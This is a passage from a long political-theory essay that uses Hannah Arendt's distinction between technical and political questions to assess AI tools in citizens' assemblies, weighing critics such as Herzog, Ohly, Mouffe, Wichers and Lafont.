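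People who rely on imagination can leave out standpoints without noticing, as Arendt herself did. In Syndicate's symposium on Linda Zerilli's book *A Democratic Theory of Judgment*, Sarah Tyson notes that Arendt called the wanderings of nomadic tribes futile, and argues that Arendt did not recognise most Indigenous peoples as having a view of the world. Zerilli, a political theorist who has defended Arendt at length, accepts that the problem is important. She replies that Arendt also wrote that when a people is annihilated, part of the common world perishes with it. This reply helps with the theory more than with the practice, because nobody can imagine the view from a position she does not believe exists. Representative thinking therefore needs some contact with the people whose positions it represents.

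### The Pentagon's problem-solvers

"Lying in Politics" is about the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American decisions on Vietnam that newspapers published in 1971. Robert McNamara had commissioned it as secretary of defense. Arendt took the term "problem-solvers" from the journalist Neil Sheehan to describe men whom the government had recruited from universities and think tanks, some of them trained in game theory and systems analysis. She praised the honesty of those who wrote the history and thought the problem-solvers intelligent, but faulted them because they "did not judge, they calculated".

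Arendt cites John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, who divided the aims of the Vietnam War into percentages: 70 per cent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 per cent to keep South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and 10 per cent to let its people enjoy a better life. She also describes how planners liked to offer three options, two of them extreme and unacceptable, so that the middle one looked like the logical solution. Arendt objected that real situations are never so neat, and that the habit kept officials from seeing all the other possibilities.

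Her main example is a memorandum that judged a certain action less likely than not to lead to general war. Arendt replied that even if the odds against war were 80 to 20, they would not justify choosing the action, because the risk was enormous and incalculable. Percentages are a safe guide only for a gambler who can afford to lose. A bet with an 80 per cent chance of winning $100,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing a $300,000 house gains $20,000 on average, since 80 per cent of $100,000 is $80,000 and 20 per cent of $300,000 is $60,000, but a family that owns nothing except the house should still refuse it.

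A decision theorist would say that this family miscalculated. If losing their home would be as bad for them as losing $1 million, the bet costs them $120,000 on average, and a correct calculation would lead them to refuse it. The gambler example therefore shows only that officials calculated badly. Arendt's word "incalculable" points to a better argument. The family can decide how much their home matters to them, but in a war somebody has to decide how bad the worst outcome would be for millions of people, many of them in another country, and no technique can calculate that.

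The Vietnam case only partly fits the phrase about calculating, because the government also went wrong by ignoring people who had calculated correctly. Much of The New York Review of Books essay describes officials refusing to look at good technical work. Intelligence analysts estimated in 1961 that 80 to 90 per cent of the Viet Cong had been recruited locally, but officials kept speaking of a conspiracy directed from abroad. The CIA told President Johnson that the fall of South Vietnam and Laos would probably not bring down the rest of the region, with the possible exception of Cambodia. The government began bombing the North against the advice of McNamara's systems analysts. Arendt acknowledged that the problem-solvers were not the root of the disaster. Cold War ideology came before them, and the aim of the war had become to preserve an image of American power.

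### Housing

Arendt discussed which questions need judgement at a 1972 conference in Toronto on her work, in an exchange that Melvyn Hill published in a 1979 collection. She separated matters that people can work out with certainty from matters for public debate, and said that housing involves both. She thought it was beyond debate that everyone should have a decent home, but that whether the homes should be racially integrated was a political question.

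When a city has 10,000 families to house, engineers can work out how many flats a site will hold, how much weight the floors must bear and what size the pipes should be. If two engineers disagree about the pipes, one has made a mistake, and residents can't find out which by debating. A planner can also estimate what it would cost to integrate the city by spreading the new homes across rich and poor districts, but residents can disagree about whether to do so without making any mistake in arithmetic. They disagree because they live in different places and want different kinds of city.

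Mary McCarthy, a novelist and close friend of Arendt's, recalled a harsher version of the argument in Partisan Review (1984). Arendt had argued in *On Revolution* that the French revolutionaries were wrong to promise relief from misery by law. At a panel on Arendt's work, McCarthy asked what would be left for politics if housing, school lunches and welfare payments were only problems of administration. Once a people had founded its republic, she could think of nothing left except war, diplomacy and a good deal of oratory. As she remembered it, Arendt agreed and did not seem troubled.

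McCarthy added that Arendt was less strict in private. She used to say that a hot breakfast would solve all the problems of New York's schools, because children who arrived hungry were unruly and could not learn. McCarthy thought there was much truth in this, but pointed out that a politician who campaigned for hot breakfasts would not be engaging in politics as Arendt defined it.

### The argument step by step

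Arendt never set out her case as a list of premises. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. A question is technical when people agree on what would count as a solution, and some method gives a result that every competent person has to accept as correct.
2. People share a world but see it from different positions, and nobody can devise a common measure for ranking those positions.
3. A political question asks what people should do together in that shared world, and the answer depends on how much each position should count.
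4. No method can therefore give an answer to a political question that everyone has to accept as correct, so political questions are not technical.
5. People deal with such questions by exchanging opinions, judging and acting together. This activity has a value of its own, because through it they show who they are and keep a world in common. (This premise carries the weight.)
6. Therefore a method that supplies a decision without this activity does not do politics more efficiently. It puts something else in the place of politics, and people lose something even if the decision is good.

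The second premise comes almost directly from Arendt, who wrote that "no common measurement or denominator can ever be devised" for the many perspectives on the public world. A utilitarian would reject it, because utilitarians treat the welfare of everyone affected as such a measure. Even people who accept the first four premises need not conclude that they ought to deliberate, because a majority vote or a coin toss also settles what to do without proving anything correct. Only the fifth premise explains why it would matter if a community settled everything in these ways.

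Arendt's most direct argument that politics is not a technical problem is that if people used speech and action only to get results, they could get the same results more easily by violence, without speaking. This is unconvincing because violence takes a lot of resources and often fails, as it did in Vietnam, so talking might simply be the better tool. Her comparison of politics with making things is a stronger argument. People make a table to have the table, but friends who play music together do it for the playing itself, and a recording would be no substitute. If politics is at all like playing music, a shortcut to the result loses much of what makes it valuable.

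How much of the value of politics lies in taking part, rather than in the results, remains open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arendt valued political activity because it lets citizens exercise their powers of agency, develop their judgement and have some effect by acting together. Better judgement and greater influence are results that other activities might also produce and that researchers could try to measure. People also differ about the value of taking part for its own sake. A resident may reasonably prefer a repaired road to an evening spent discussing it. Arendt can tell him what he would be missing, but by her own account she cannot prove that he should want it.

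### Who decides what is technical?

Critics have long objected that Arendt's distinction between administration and politics cannot be sustained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the problem to her picture of the economy as a very large household, concerned with the necessities of life. This picture obscures the fact that a modern economy is also a structure of power, in which some people bear far heavier burdens than others. It also makes it hard for her to account for struggles over where the boundary lies. For example, people once regarded a husband's violence towards his wife as a private matter, and those who changed the law first had to establish that it was a public one.

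The housing example has the same weakness. Agreement that everyone should have a decent home breaks down once people have to define "decent", which could mean one room for a family or one for each child. Money the city spends on flats also cannot go to clinics. Even a safety standard involves deciding how much risk tenants should run to keep rents down. The members of the Snohomish assembly met this difficulty when they argued over whether the county should drop a system at an error rate of 5 or 15 per cent. An audit can measure the errors but cannot determine how many errors residents should tolerate.

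A reply to the critics can start from Arendt's answer in Toronto, where she drew the line between political and technical questions within each subject, rather than putting war on one side and housing on the other. One can then accept the critics' point and add that where the line falls is itself a matter for public debate. This means giving up the exclusion of welfare that troubled McCarthy. But the numbered argument still holds, because showing that a supposedly technical question is in dispute enlarges the sphere of politics.

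With this repair, Arendt can no longer say in advance which questions belong to experts. The public may reopen any question, including those that experts have answered correctly. Residents could vote, for example, to ignore the engineers' figure for the strength of a floor. Arendt would say that they were denying a fact, not expressing an opinion. But people often disagree about whether something is an established fact, and the distinction between fact and opinion does not settle those cases by itself.

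### A standard for judging between opinions

Habermas, whose two tracks of public life Landemore wanted to supplement with a third, made a different complaint in 1977. Dunn reports him as saying that Arendt had opened a "yawning abyss between knowledge and opinion" that no argument could close. He thought that if political opinions cannot be true or false, people who discuss them are only exchanging preferences, and if they happen to agree, they have no rational ground for it. Habermas wanted a form of discussion in which people give way only to the better argument, and so can expect to reach agreement.

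Zerilli replies that this misses Arendt's purpose. In Zerilli's reading, Arendt shows a "stunning indifference" to how a society should choose between competing opinions because she thought losing a common world was a greater danger to democracy than a shortage of ways to settle disputes. On this view, people maintain a common world by speaking about it from different positions. Tyson describes one of Zerilli's examples in the Syndicate discussion. The George W. Bush administration justified the invasion of Iraq with false claims about weapons of mass destruction. The public came to know that the claims were false, but very little followed, and citizens did not join in any public reckoning over what the truth meant.

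The example shows that establishing the truth is not enough. Calling for a reckoning still relies on standards, because it implies that some responses to the facts are better than others. Tyson quotes the political theorist Ronald Beiner, who asks what would ensure that such exchanges turn out critical rather than reactionary. As Tyson understands Zerilli, a theory that guaranteed the right outcome would have to deny people's freedom to reach the wrong one. This is consistent with Arendt, but it doesn't reassure a minority waiting for the outcome.

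Dunn thinks Zerilli concedes too much. If Arendt wanted a variety of opinions only for its own sake, people would be speaking in public merely to preserve a space for doing so. He argues that agreement matters to Arendt and that she objected only to coerced agreement. He cites her statement that judgement rests on "potential agreement with others". Kant had also held that people who argue must have some hope of agreeing, or they would have no reason to argue.

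*The Human Condition* supports Dunn here. In a line that Canovan quotes, Arendt describes practical politics as "subject to the agreement of many". She also says a common world can end in two ways, either under tyranny, when people become so isolated that nobody can agree with anybody else, or in mass society, when everyone repeats and extends a neighbour's point of view. She regarded both as disasters, which suggests that she cared about agreement but did not want as much of it as possible.

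Dunn also finds in Arendt's work a modest standard by which opinions can be better or worse without being true or false. Two people who disagree about gun control might not listen to each other. Or one of them, a lifelong member of the National Rifle Association, might try to see the matter as someone whose life has been changed by a mass shooting would, while the other makes a similar effort. They might still disagree, but on Dunn's reading of Arendt, both opinions are more valid in the second case because each takes account of more than one position.

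Dunn admits that this account would probably not satisfy Habermas. It treats a racist opinion as worse than others but not false. Jonathan Peter Schwartz, another of Arendt's interpreters, argues that anyone who seriously considers other people's standpoints will arrive at something like human rights. Dunn doubts this, since a rational sociopath could study other people's views in order to use them. Dunn's standard also depends on how a person formed an opinion, which others cannot easily check. When two people have both considered other standpoints and still disagree, the standard does not determine whose view should prevail. An assembly with a deadline therefore also needs a voting rule, which Arendt does not provide.

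Dunn notes that Landemore joined this dispute in a 2018 review, questioning how far Zerilli's Arendt differs from Habermas and other deliberative democrats. If Dunn's reading is right, the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, and the fifth premise does not make agreement suspect. Whether a group had acted politically in Arendt's sense would depend on whether its members arrived at their joint statement by considering one another's positions, and nobody could tell that from the wording.

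## Whether Arendt's argument counts against AI in assemblies

Arendt came closest to describing the politics she wanted when she wrote about citizens' councils, and some of her readers think citizens' assemblies could provide that kind of politics. If they are right, her argument is a reason to protect assemblies, and possibly to keep some kinds of software out of them.

### Wards and councils

In *On Revolution*, her 1963 book on the American and French revolutions, Arendt complained that the US Constitution gave citizens power but no place to use it. Elected representatives had rooms to debate in, but other citizens could only vote. Thomas Jefferson saw this as a danger late in life. In letters of 1816 he proposed dividing each county into wards small enough for every resident to take part in public business in person. He said little about what the wards would do, except that if people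 began them for a single purpose, they would soon find others.

Arendt thought people in later revolutions kept reinventing the idea without having heard of it. In Paris in 1871, Russia in 1905 and 1917, and Hungary in 1956, people formed councils that no party had planned. Writers and artists in Budapest started councils in coffee houses, and students, soldiers and neighbours started others. Within days, these councils were choosing deputies for regional councils.

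Arendt preferred councils to parties because she thought a representative could look after people's interests but not their opinions. Anyone can find out that a tenant has an interest in lower rents. But people form opinions by discussing a subject with others, so those who have never had the chance have only moods, and a representative has no opinion of theirs to pass on.

Arendt's system could also include more people while keeping each council small. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Lost Treasure of Arendt's Council System* (2013) describes the political theorist James Muldoon's reading, in which the members of each council agree on one person to send to the next level. With councils of 100, France's 67 million people would need 670,000 local councils, then 6,700, then 67, then a single national body. In Landemore's plan for the same number of assemblies, software carries ideas between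 them. In Arendt's system, delegates would do this, and their neighbours could question them afterwards. Only one person in 100 would get beyond the local level, and Arendt expected most people not to take part at all. Still, she did not object to many people taking part, provided they met in small groups.

### Volunteers and lotteries

Roger Berkowitz, who directs the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, argued for assemblies at its 2021 conference. In *Sortition, Republicanism, and Citizen Power*, the text of his talk, he calls them "in many ways the lost space of republican freedom" that Jefferson and Arendt valued. Berkowitz (2021), in *Revitalizing American Democracy*, prefers to see assemblies as reviving an American tradition, whereas supporters of sortition often treat the Constitution as a betrayal of Athenian democracy. His model is the jury, in which ordinary people are used to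 setting aside their own interests and judging what is right. The introduction to *HA Journal Volume X*, which collects the conference talks, says that some people expect assemblies to produce better policies, while others care more about what assemblies do for the people in them. It sides with the second group, whose view is close to the fifth premise of Arendt's argument, that deliberating is valuable in itself.

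But the members of Arendt's councils were the people who cared enough to turn up, not people chosen by lot. David Van Reybrouck, a campaigner for assemblies who spoke after Berkowitz, pointed out that she never wrote about sortition, and that scholars in the 1950s poorly understood how Athens used it. This may explain why she didn't discuss lotteries, but she did say who should take part. She wrote that only those who had shown their concern by joining a council would have a right to be heard, that this would end general suffrage as we know it, and that everyone else would enjoy freedom from politics.

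Isaac (1994) argues that this "elite" is democratic, though most commentators see Arendt as an opponent of democracy. In a master's thesis on the councils, Nitzlader attributes the limits of Arendt's vision to her excluding the "Social Question", the problem of poverty, from politics. Yet material circumstances affect who can take part, so people who are absent, such as a nurse who misses a ward meeting because of night shifts, have not always chosen freedom from politics.

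An assembly combines a lottery with volunteering. In Snohomish County, people who received a random invitation still had to volunteer, and payment and childcare allowed some to do so who would never have reached a council in a coffee house. But a resident who cared deeply and got no invitation could not join, and the members could not choose their own subject or put their proposals into effect. Berkowitz's comparison works well for what members do in the assembly, but less well for how they get there and how much power they have.

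### What algorithms may crowd out

In *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), the philosopher Lisa Herzog considers what happens to "Arendtian practices" when software takes over decisions. She uses the term for encounters in which people treat each other as equals, exchange opinions and may start something new. These encounters can happen outside official politics. In one of her examples, strangers in a bookshop start talking about a bestseller, recommend novels to each other and decide to found a book club.

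Recommendation software also suggests books, but it differs from the conversation on each of the three ideas that Herzog takes from Arendt:

- Plurality: the software treats a customer as a set of data points, such as age, location and past purchases. These are part of what she is, not who she is. More data would put her in a narrower category, but still in a category.
- Natality: the software assumes that past patterns will continue. In the same way, a hiring program that learns from a company's present staff will look for more people like them, and can repeat old discrimination.
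- Judgment: the people in the bookshop can ask for reasons and persuade each other. A job applicant whom a program has rejected can only guess at its criteria and adjust the next application to suit.

Part of Herzog's argument has dated because she was writing about systems that each did one kind of task. She says a recipe program could not realise that the dinner guests would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship problems. A chatbot can now suggest that, and will often revise its answer when somebody argues with it. Her point about responsibility has held up better. If a friend proposes pizza and the evening goes badly, she has to explain herself to the guests. A chatbot can explain its suggestion too, but unlike her, it has no standing with the guests that it could lose.

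Herzog would give algorithms tasks with a settled goal and a clear test of success. She would leave to people the cases in which they must work out what the goal is, as when a social worker finds that a client's difficulties fit none of the boxes on a questionnaire. Between these extremes, software might collect and display many individual judgements, so long as people interpret the results themselves.

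Most of Herzog's contrast concerns machines that decide, so it does not apply to a program that translates a speech. But two of her worries also apply to machines that only assist. People tend to trust automated systems too much, so a suggested grouping of proposals can become the final one without anybody choosing to accept it. Harmless uses can also add up. Herzog imagines a team of welfare officials whose daily meeting to share out cases is replaced by an allocation system. The system may share out the cases well, but the meeting also gave the officials a chance to ask whether they were pursuing the right goals. Similarly, assembly members may learn why a proposal matters to someone else while they spend a tedious hour sorting notes on a wall.

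### Can software act?

In *Can and Should Language Models Act Politically?* (2024), Lukas Ohly of Goethe University Frankfurt argues that AI cannot act in Arendt's sense. He gives three main reasons. A language model cannot share an opinion with anyone, because its text comes from calculation rather than negotiation. It cannot begin anything, because its output follows from its program and training data. And it has no self that could differ from other people's, since the same model develops a different profile for each user.

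The argument about causes would apply to humans too, because their decisions may also have causes. Ohly replies that a child adapts to other people as an individual who was distinct from the start, but anyone who doubts that humans are exempt from causation can doubt this too. He also cites ChatGPT's tendency to summarise both sides, but this shows how a company trained its product, not what any such system could do. The dispute matters when software takes a participant's place, but it hardly matters for most work in an assembly, because a translation program, for example, can be useful without holding opinions.

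Ohly has a better argument here, which would hold however capable the software was. If a system correctly predicts that a voter will turn against her candidate within eight months, and therefore stops her from voting for him today, she has lost her political freedom even though the prediction was right. For Ohly, a government that ran on such predictions would be following an instruction manual, which is production rather than action.

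He concludes that digital discussion should be measured against talking face to face. This is a poor test for people with no common language, who may understand each other better online than in person. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, also start from Arendt but find politics in exchanges that look private. For example, people who ask ChatGPT to describe them go on to edit the description, share it and dispute it with others. Longo and Kudina think political meaning comes from this public testing, not from the code. They also think people can judge a system without seeing inside it, as gig workers do when they learn to game ride-share pricing. If so, an assembly member may use an opaque tool alone and still take part in shared judgement, provided she brings its output back to the group.

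### Ten minutes of questions before a meeting

Shutaro Aoyama has built a tool that depends on this step from private reflection to public talk. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Schneier identifies him as a colleague of Takahiro Anno, the founder of Digital Democracy 2030, a Japanese project to develop open-source tools for democracy. Aoyama believes that many people enter arguments before working out their own position. *People Don't Know What They Want*, an essay apparently by him, observes that even Fishkin's Deliberative Polls are designed on the assumption that participants arrive with views to change.

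With the tool described in *Know Thy Self* (Berkowitz, 2026), each participant spends about ten minutes before a meeting answering yes-or-no questions on a phone. The AI generates the questions as it goes along. Someone might start out feeling that school lunches should be better. By the end, she knows that she is less concerned about cost than about whether making lunches free has lowered their quality. She also knows that she only suspects it has, and that if she is right, she would consider asking parents to pay part of the price.

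Berkowitz illustrates the idea with a session in Ota City, where twenty residents met to discuss local policy. A woman whose children had gone through the public schools said firmly that school lunches had got worse. The facilitator asked whether that was a fact or an impression. She said it was an impression and that she was not sure she had evidence. According to Aoyama, the exchange turned a clash of slogans into a shared inquiry, and the group finished with three concrete proposals that took account of trade-offs.

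The facilitator, not the AI, asked the question in this story, so the story is better evidence for asking such questions aloud than for asking them on a phone. Nineteen other people watched the woman reconsider, which may have made it easier for them to do the same. If she had admitted her doubt to an app the night before, she would have arrived with a more careful opinion, but nobody would have seen her change her mind.

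The question also shaped the discussion, because "fact or impression" leaves out a third possibility, that she was judging what makes a good lunch. She might have preferred meals cooked at the school to meals from a central kitchen, even with the same nutrients. Berkowitz says the tool can resolve factual disagreements such as whether quality has declined. More exactly, it can show people that they don't know. To find out, the residents would have to agree on what counts as quality, and then somebody would have to compare old and new menus.

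Aoyama also worries about shaping. An earlier version of his tool offered to draft a proposal for the participant after a short exchange. Users loved it, but he felt it was wrong. Now the AI may question people, reflect their views back and test them, but participants must write their final position themselves. He accepts the extra effort as part of what makes the position theirs. In *Friction Is A Civic Virtue*, Berkowitz (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in general. He wants people to keep noticing when they are using it, because they stop thinking about a tool that works too smoothly. This is in tension with his hope that Aoyama's preparation could make assemblies faster and cheaper.

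The ban on drafting is easy to check, but much of the AI's influence comes before participants start writing. Aoyama acknowledges that the AI chooses which question to ask first and which of five concerns to treat as the main one. If the AI asks about parents paying part of the cost, a woman who had never thought of it may write in her own words that she supports it.

Every good question directs people's attention, so helping people think cannot be sharply separated from shaping what they think. A more useful test is whether people can notice the direction and resist it. The residents of Ota City all heard the facilitator's question, and any of them could have objected to it, but people answering on their phones do not know what the others were asked. Organisers could show everyone the questions at the start of the meeting and ask what was missing. With thousands of participants, they could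 also randomise the order of the questions. If the final positions varied with the order, the tool would be doing more than revealing what people already thought.

### The technologists' "plurality"

Anno's work is connected to another group that uses Arendt's vocabulary. According to archive.tw, he decided to run for governor of Tokyo after a conversation with Audrey Tang about "broad listening", the use of AI to hear from very large numbers of people. The idea comes from *Plurality*, Tang's book with the economist Glen Weyl. The book credits Arendt's *The Human Condition* for its picture of society as a web of overlapping groups, rather than a collection of isolated individuals or a single whole.

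The claim is about half fair. Tang and Weyl share Arendt's belief that differences between people are permanent and valuable. But she was writing about unique persons, and a list of the groups someone belongs to describes only what that person is, not who they are. Arendt wrote that interests belong to groups, while opinions "never belong to groups but exclusively to individuals". Broad listening may also help a politician hear 100,000 people who never hear one another.

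Tang sounds closer to Arendt in archive.tw's *A Dialogue with Hiroki Azuma* (2026), proposing to put AI inside the loops human communities already have rather than put people inside a technological loop. By that standard, software should serve a conversation people are already having.

### The argument applied to each task

An Arendtian has little reason to object to selecting assembly members by software. Once organisers have decided which traits to balance, anyone competent can check whether a program has met the quotas and given people a fair chance, so the task is technical in the sense of the first premise. Choosing the traits is still political. The list used in Snohomish County, for example, leaves open whether the group should also match the county's mix of tenants and homeowners. The program does sort people by what they are, but only to bring them into an assembly where they can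 show who they are.

AI translation brings more positions into the discussion without deciding between them, so Arendt's argument applies to it only when a dispute depends on how a word is translated. If a speaker demands "decent" housing, the program may have to choose between a word that means "adequate" and one that means "respectable", and her listeners will not know that there was a choice.

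An AI facilitator can divide an hour equally among ten people, and nobody needs to deliberate about the division. But facilitation also involves deciding whether a remark is off topic, which is a political judgement because it settles which concerns count. The Snohomish members who wrote environmental proposals outside their remit began something the organisers had not planned. An AI facilitator that kept strictly to the remit would have prevented this, the most Arendtian episode of the assembly. Members would therefore need a person they could appeal to, or the power to overrule the software by a vote.

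Summary is a harder case, because Arendt thought opinions needed sorting. She believed that a chaos of raw opinions invites a strongman to mould them into one, and she admired the original idea of the US Senate as a place for sifting them. But she thought no single mind, however wise, could do this. The work needed "a body of men, chosen for the purpose", who would test opinions against each other. On this view, a model could suggest which of 50,000 proposals are the same, but people should check its groupings and make the final decision. If a panel of 100 members divided the proposals equally and spent a minute on each, every member would read 500 in a little over eight hours. They could then argue about the doubtful cases.

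With mediation, the effect depends on what members do with the draft. If each member approves it after finding a phrase that covers their own concern, they have reached a result without considering anyone else's position, and by the sixth premise something else has taken the place of politics. If they ask who wanted each clause, and rewrite it, the draft gives them a common object to discuss. The same is true of a text by a human committee. Both cases can produce a high approval rate, so organisers would have to look at how members reached their agreement.

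The argument has most force against delegation. An AI delegate might protect a person's interest, for example by checking whether a housing plan would raise her rent. But it cannot report the opinion she would have formed in discussion, because she has not had the discussion. It can only estimate that opinion from what she said earlier, and even if the estimate is good, she has missed the activity that is valuable according to the fifth premise.

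Elected representatives stand in for absent people too, and Arendt criticised them for it. Assembly members also deliberate while nearly everyone else stays at home, so an Arendtian who accepts assemblies cannot reject AI delegates merely because they act for others. But the forty members of an assembly form their own opinions and can explain them to their neighbours. If 870,000 AI delegates debated on behalf of everyone in the county, no resident would have formed an opinion by taking part.

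## Objections from conflict, mass politics and civic education

Arendt assumes that deliberating is valuable in itself, a premise that a resident who would rather have his road repaired can reject. Other critics of AI in assemblies care more about effects. They ask who loses when a group agrees, who can make a government act, whether people learn to govern themselves, and why a minority should accept a decision that software helped to make.

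### Conflict and consensus

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, criticised the hope that fair discussion could lead everyone to agree. Followers of Habermas admit that it rarely does but blame practical obstacles, such as people's inability to set their own interests aside. Mouffe thinks that "a fully inclusive rational consensus" is impossible in principle, because people enter politics with passions and as members of groups that define themselves partly against each other. If she is right, every agreement leaves somebody out, and calling it rational makes that person look unreasonable.

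Her alternative is agonism, the view that democracy should keep conflict open and legitimate. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she contrasts enemies with adversaries. Two adversaries may never agree about private schools, for example, but each accepts that the other has the right to keep campaigning and may win next time.

HennyGe Wichers's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* applies a related idea from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to AI. Berlin held that some values, such as justice and mercy, conflict permanently, so no political arrangement can satisfy them all. Wichers concludes that democracy's merit is that it "institutionalizes losing", because courts, opposition parties and second chambers let people whose values lost today try again. An AI system, she argues, must instead optimise for something, and "to optimize is to choose". Its designers make that choice before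 anyone takes part, and the people affected cannot vote on it. Her main example is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that Google DeepMind designed to find statements a group would endorse. She calls the problem categorical, meaning that a better objective would not solve it.

Berlin's premise that values permanently conflict doesn't show that people cannot agree, or that they shouldn't try. Values can conflict within one person, as when a judge has to choose between a just sentence and a merciful one. Three judges could all agree on mercy and still give up some justice. Wichers also needs either Mouffe's claim about groups or the more modest claim that people should be able to reopen any agreement.

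The argument also does not extend from the Habermas Machine to all AI systems, because a system can optimise without favouring consensus. Suppose that 100 residents vote on statements about closing a village school. Sixty agree that it should close, and 95 agree that the council should listen to families first. A program that selects the statement with the broadest support would choose the second, which doesn't settle whether the school should close. A program that selects the statement with the most even split would choose the first, using the same votes.

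Somebody still has to decide which program to run, so Wichers is right that the choice is political. But assemblies make similar choices without AI, such as Snohomish County's 80 per cent rule, which also favoured consensus. It matters more whether the people affected can change the rule. Sometimes they can, even when the rule is an algorithm. Doctors, patients and donor families in the United States argued for about ten years over the formula for allocating donated kidneys, including how much a patient's age should count, before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept. Assembly members could likewise look at their votes sorted in several ways and choose which version to discuss.

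Wichers allows for such uses, saying that AI can map disagreements "without choosing a side". She also approves of the chatbot that the Japanese party Team Mirai used to gather voters' suggestions, because the party then had to defend its own choices at an election. She could not approve of either if every optimiser settled what politics should leave open. Her argument works better if limited to tools whose output stands as the group's decision although the group had no say in what the tool was for. An assembly run entirely by people can make a similar mistake if it reports only what its members agreed on. Publishing the failed drafts, with the votes for each, would give the losing side something to campaign with.

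### Individuals and organisations

Mouffe sees politics as a contest between groups, but citizens' assemblies select individuals by lottery. If tenants face a rent rise, an assembly of 40 might include 12 of them, who give their opinions and then go home. A tenants' union with 5,000 members can withhold rent, bargain with the landlords and act again next year if the landlords break the agreement. Enlarging the assembly to 40,000 would bring in 12,000 tenants, but they would still have no organisation, and politicians could ignore them once the assembly closed.

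Critics who start from this contrast accuse supporters of AI in assemblies of technosolutionism, which means treating social difficulties as defects that technology can fix. The technology writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the idea in 2013. AI looks like a remedy for too few seats, slow translation and expensive facilitators, but it does little about citizens' lack of organisations. It may make that problem worse by making it easy for governments to consult people one at a time. Focusing on technical defects also draws attention away from who owns the software. A government that ran thousands of assemblies on models from three or four companies would give those companies a new market and a role in public debate, including debate about how to regulate them.

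Lasting groups also make some compromises possible. People who will meet again have a reason to keep a bargain, and losers who expect another chance have a reason to accept defeat. In Minnesota, the organising group ISAIAH brings together churches, Muslim centres, childcare workers, rural residents and Black barbershops. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim members, barbershop members and some rural members supported the ruling. The groups' leaders had been meeting regularly for years, and they kept the coalition together. In 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority. Forty strangers in a citizens' assembly that ends after three weekends have less reason to repair such a split.

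One successful coalition does not show that organised groups usually behave this well. Germany in the 1920s had a dense network of clubs and associations, which helped the Nazis rise. Many people also belong to no party or union, and a lottery can reach them. The objection does not count against the tools themselves. A union could use software to group its members' demands before a wage negotiation, and its elected officers would still do the bargaining. The objection is strongest against treating assemblies as a replacement for organisations. Whether assemblies draw money and attention away from parties and unions is a factual question. The ownership of AI models can also change. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, point to public AI projects in Spain and Switzerland, though they accept that public models may be expensive and, at first, not as good.

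### Deferring to an assembly

Another objection concerns why people outside an assembly should accept what it decides. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) objects to any reform that bypasses deliberation among citizens and expects them to defer blindly to somebody else. Deference is blind, in her sense, when citizens have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have reached themselves with the relevant information.

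This leaves room for much trust. A union member who follows her union's advice on a pensions bill may know nothing about the bill, but she is not deferring blindly, because the union shares her aims. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin is deferring blindly, and so is someone who leaves a decision to an expert whose competence she has good reason to trust but whose values she does not know. Lafont argues that being free to withdraw consent later does not help, because people could consent to a dictator on the same terms.

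Lafont thinks that citizens who must accept the decisions of a random sample are in the coin-tosser's position. The sample's members may resemble the public at first, but they change their minds as they learn, and nobody else goes through the same process. Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020) quotes the abstract of an earlier paper, in which she argued that generally using mini-publics to shape policy would make the whole system less legitimate. On this view, running a thousand assemblies with binding powers would be worse than running one.

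But deference to a representative assembly is not always blind. Suppose an assembly votes 70 to 30 for a plan. A citizen who has no idea what she would have concluded can reason that, as an ordinary member of the public, she would have had about a 70 per cent chance of supporting it. Lafont accepts a similar point about majority rule, that a citizen does not defer blindly to the majority if she has good reason to believe majority rule will give her what she wants more often than any other rule.

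This reasoning fails for people who know their interests are unusual, such as a wheelchair user when an assembly is redesigning the buses. A larger assembly would make the 70 per cent figure more precise, but it would not help her judge whether she would have been among the other 30 per cent.

Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) gives a reply from supporters of sortition: pair a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one. The public could then examine a proposal before it became law, and voters could punish the politicians who passed it. This is sensible, but adopting it means conceding much of Lafont's point, because part of the law's legitimacy would come from the election. Lafont defends assemblies that inform public debate and leave the decision to others. Her objection therefore counts against plans to give assemblies the final say, with or without AI,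 but not against Snohomish County's assembly, which only gave advice.

### Making decisions or making citizens

Taking part in an assembly can also change its members. *Politics Cannot be Simulated*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, contrasts two purposes of civic life, aggregating preferences and forming citizens. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to make legal mistakes, but he valued them because they taught each juror "not to recoil before the responsibility of his own actions".

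Cosmos Institute argues that almost all AI projects for democracy serve to aggregate opinions. Software can sort a thousand people's opinions very accurately without giving any of them practice in governing, and the cheaper this sorting becomes, the harder it will be to replace. The institute holds that better design would not help, because people become citizens by sharing responsibility for consequences with others whose lives are tied to theirs. At most, it argues, AI can make it easier to start doing this, for example by explaining a council's planning document to a resident.

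Arendt thought that taking part had value whatever its effects, but this objection includes the prediction that people who have practised political judgement will judge better afterwards. Practice does not guarantee good judgement. Athens is the essay's model of a state that shaped its citizens, and those citizens voted to execute their own generals after the battle of Arginusae.

The objection is also a reason to expand assemblies. Athens had about 30,000 citizens and drew a new Council of 500 by lot every year, or one seat for every 60 citizens. Snohomish County's assembly had one seat for about every 22,000 residents, too few to educate the county however well it went. Providing the kind of civic education that Tocqueville admired would require far more people to deliberate and far more facilitators, and AI might relieve the shortage of facilitators. Software cannot form citizens, but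 assembly members could learn by deliberating with its help, as jurors learn from what they do in the jury room.

Chwalisz and colleagues therefore look at what people do when they use a tool. They list seven "deliberative muscles", abilities that grow with use and weaken without it: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They sort tools with a test borrowed from the scientist David Krakauer, which is to take the tool away and see what people can still do. People who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus complements their ability. A tool competes with an ability if the ability declines once the tool is gone.

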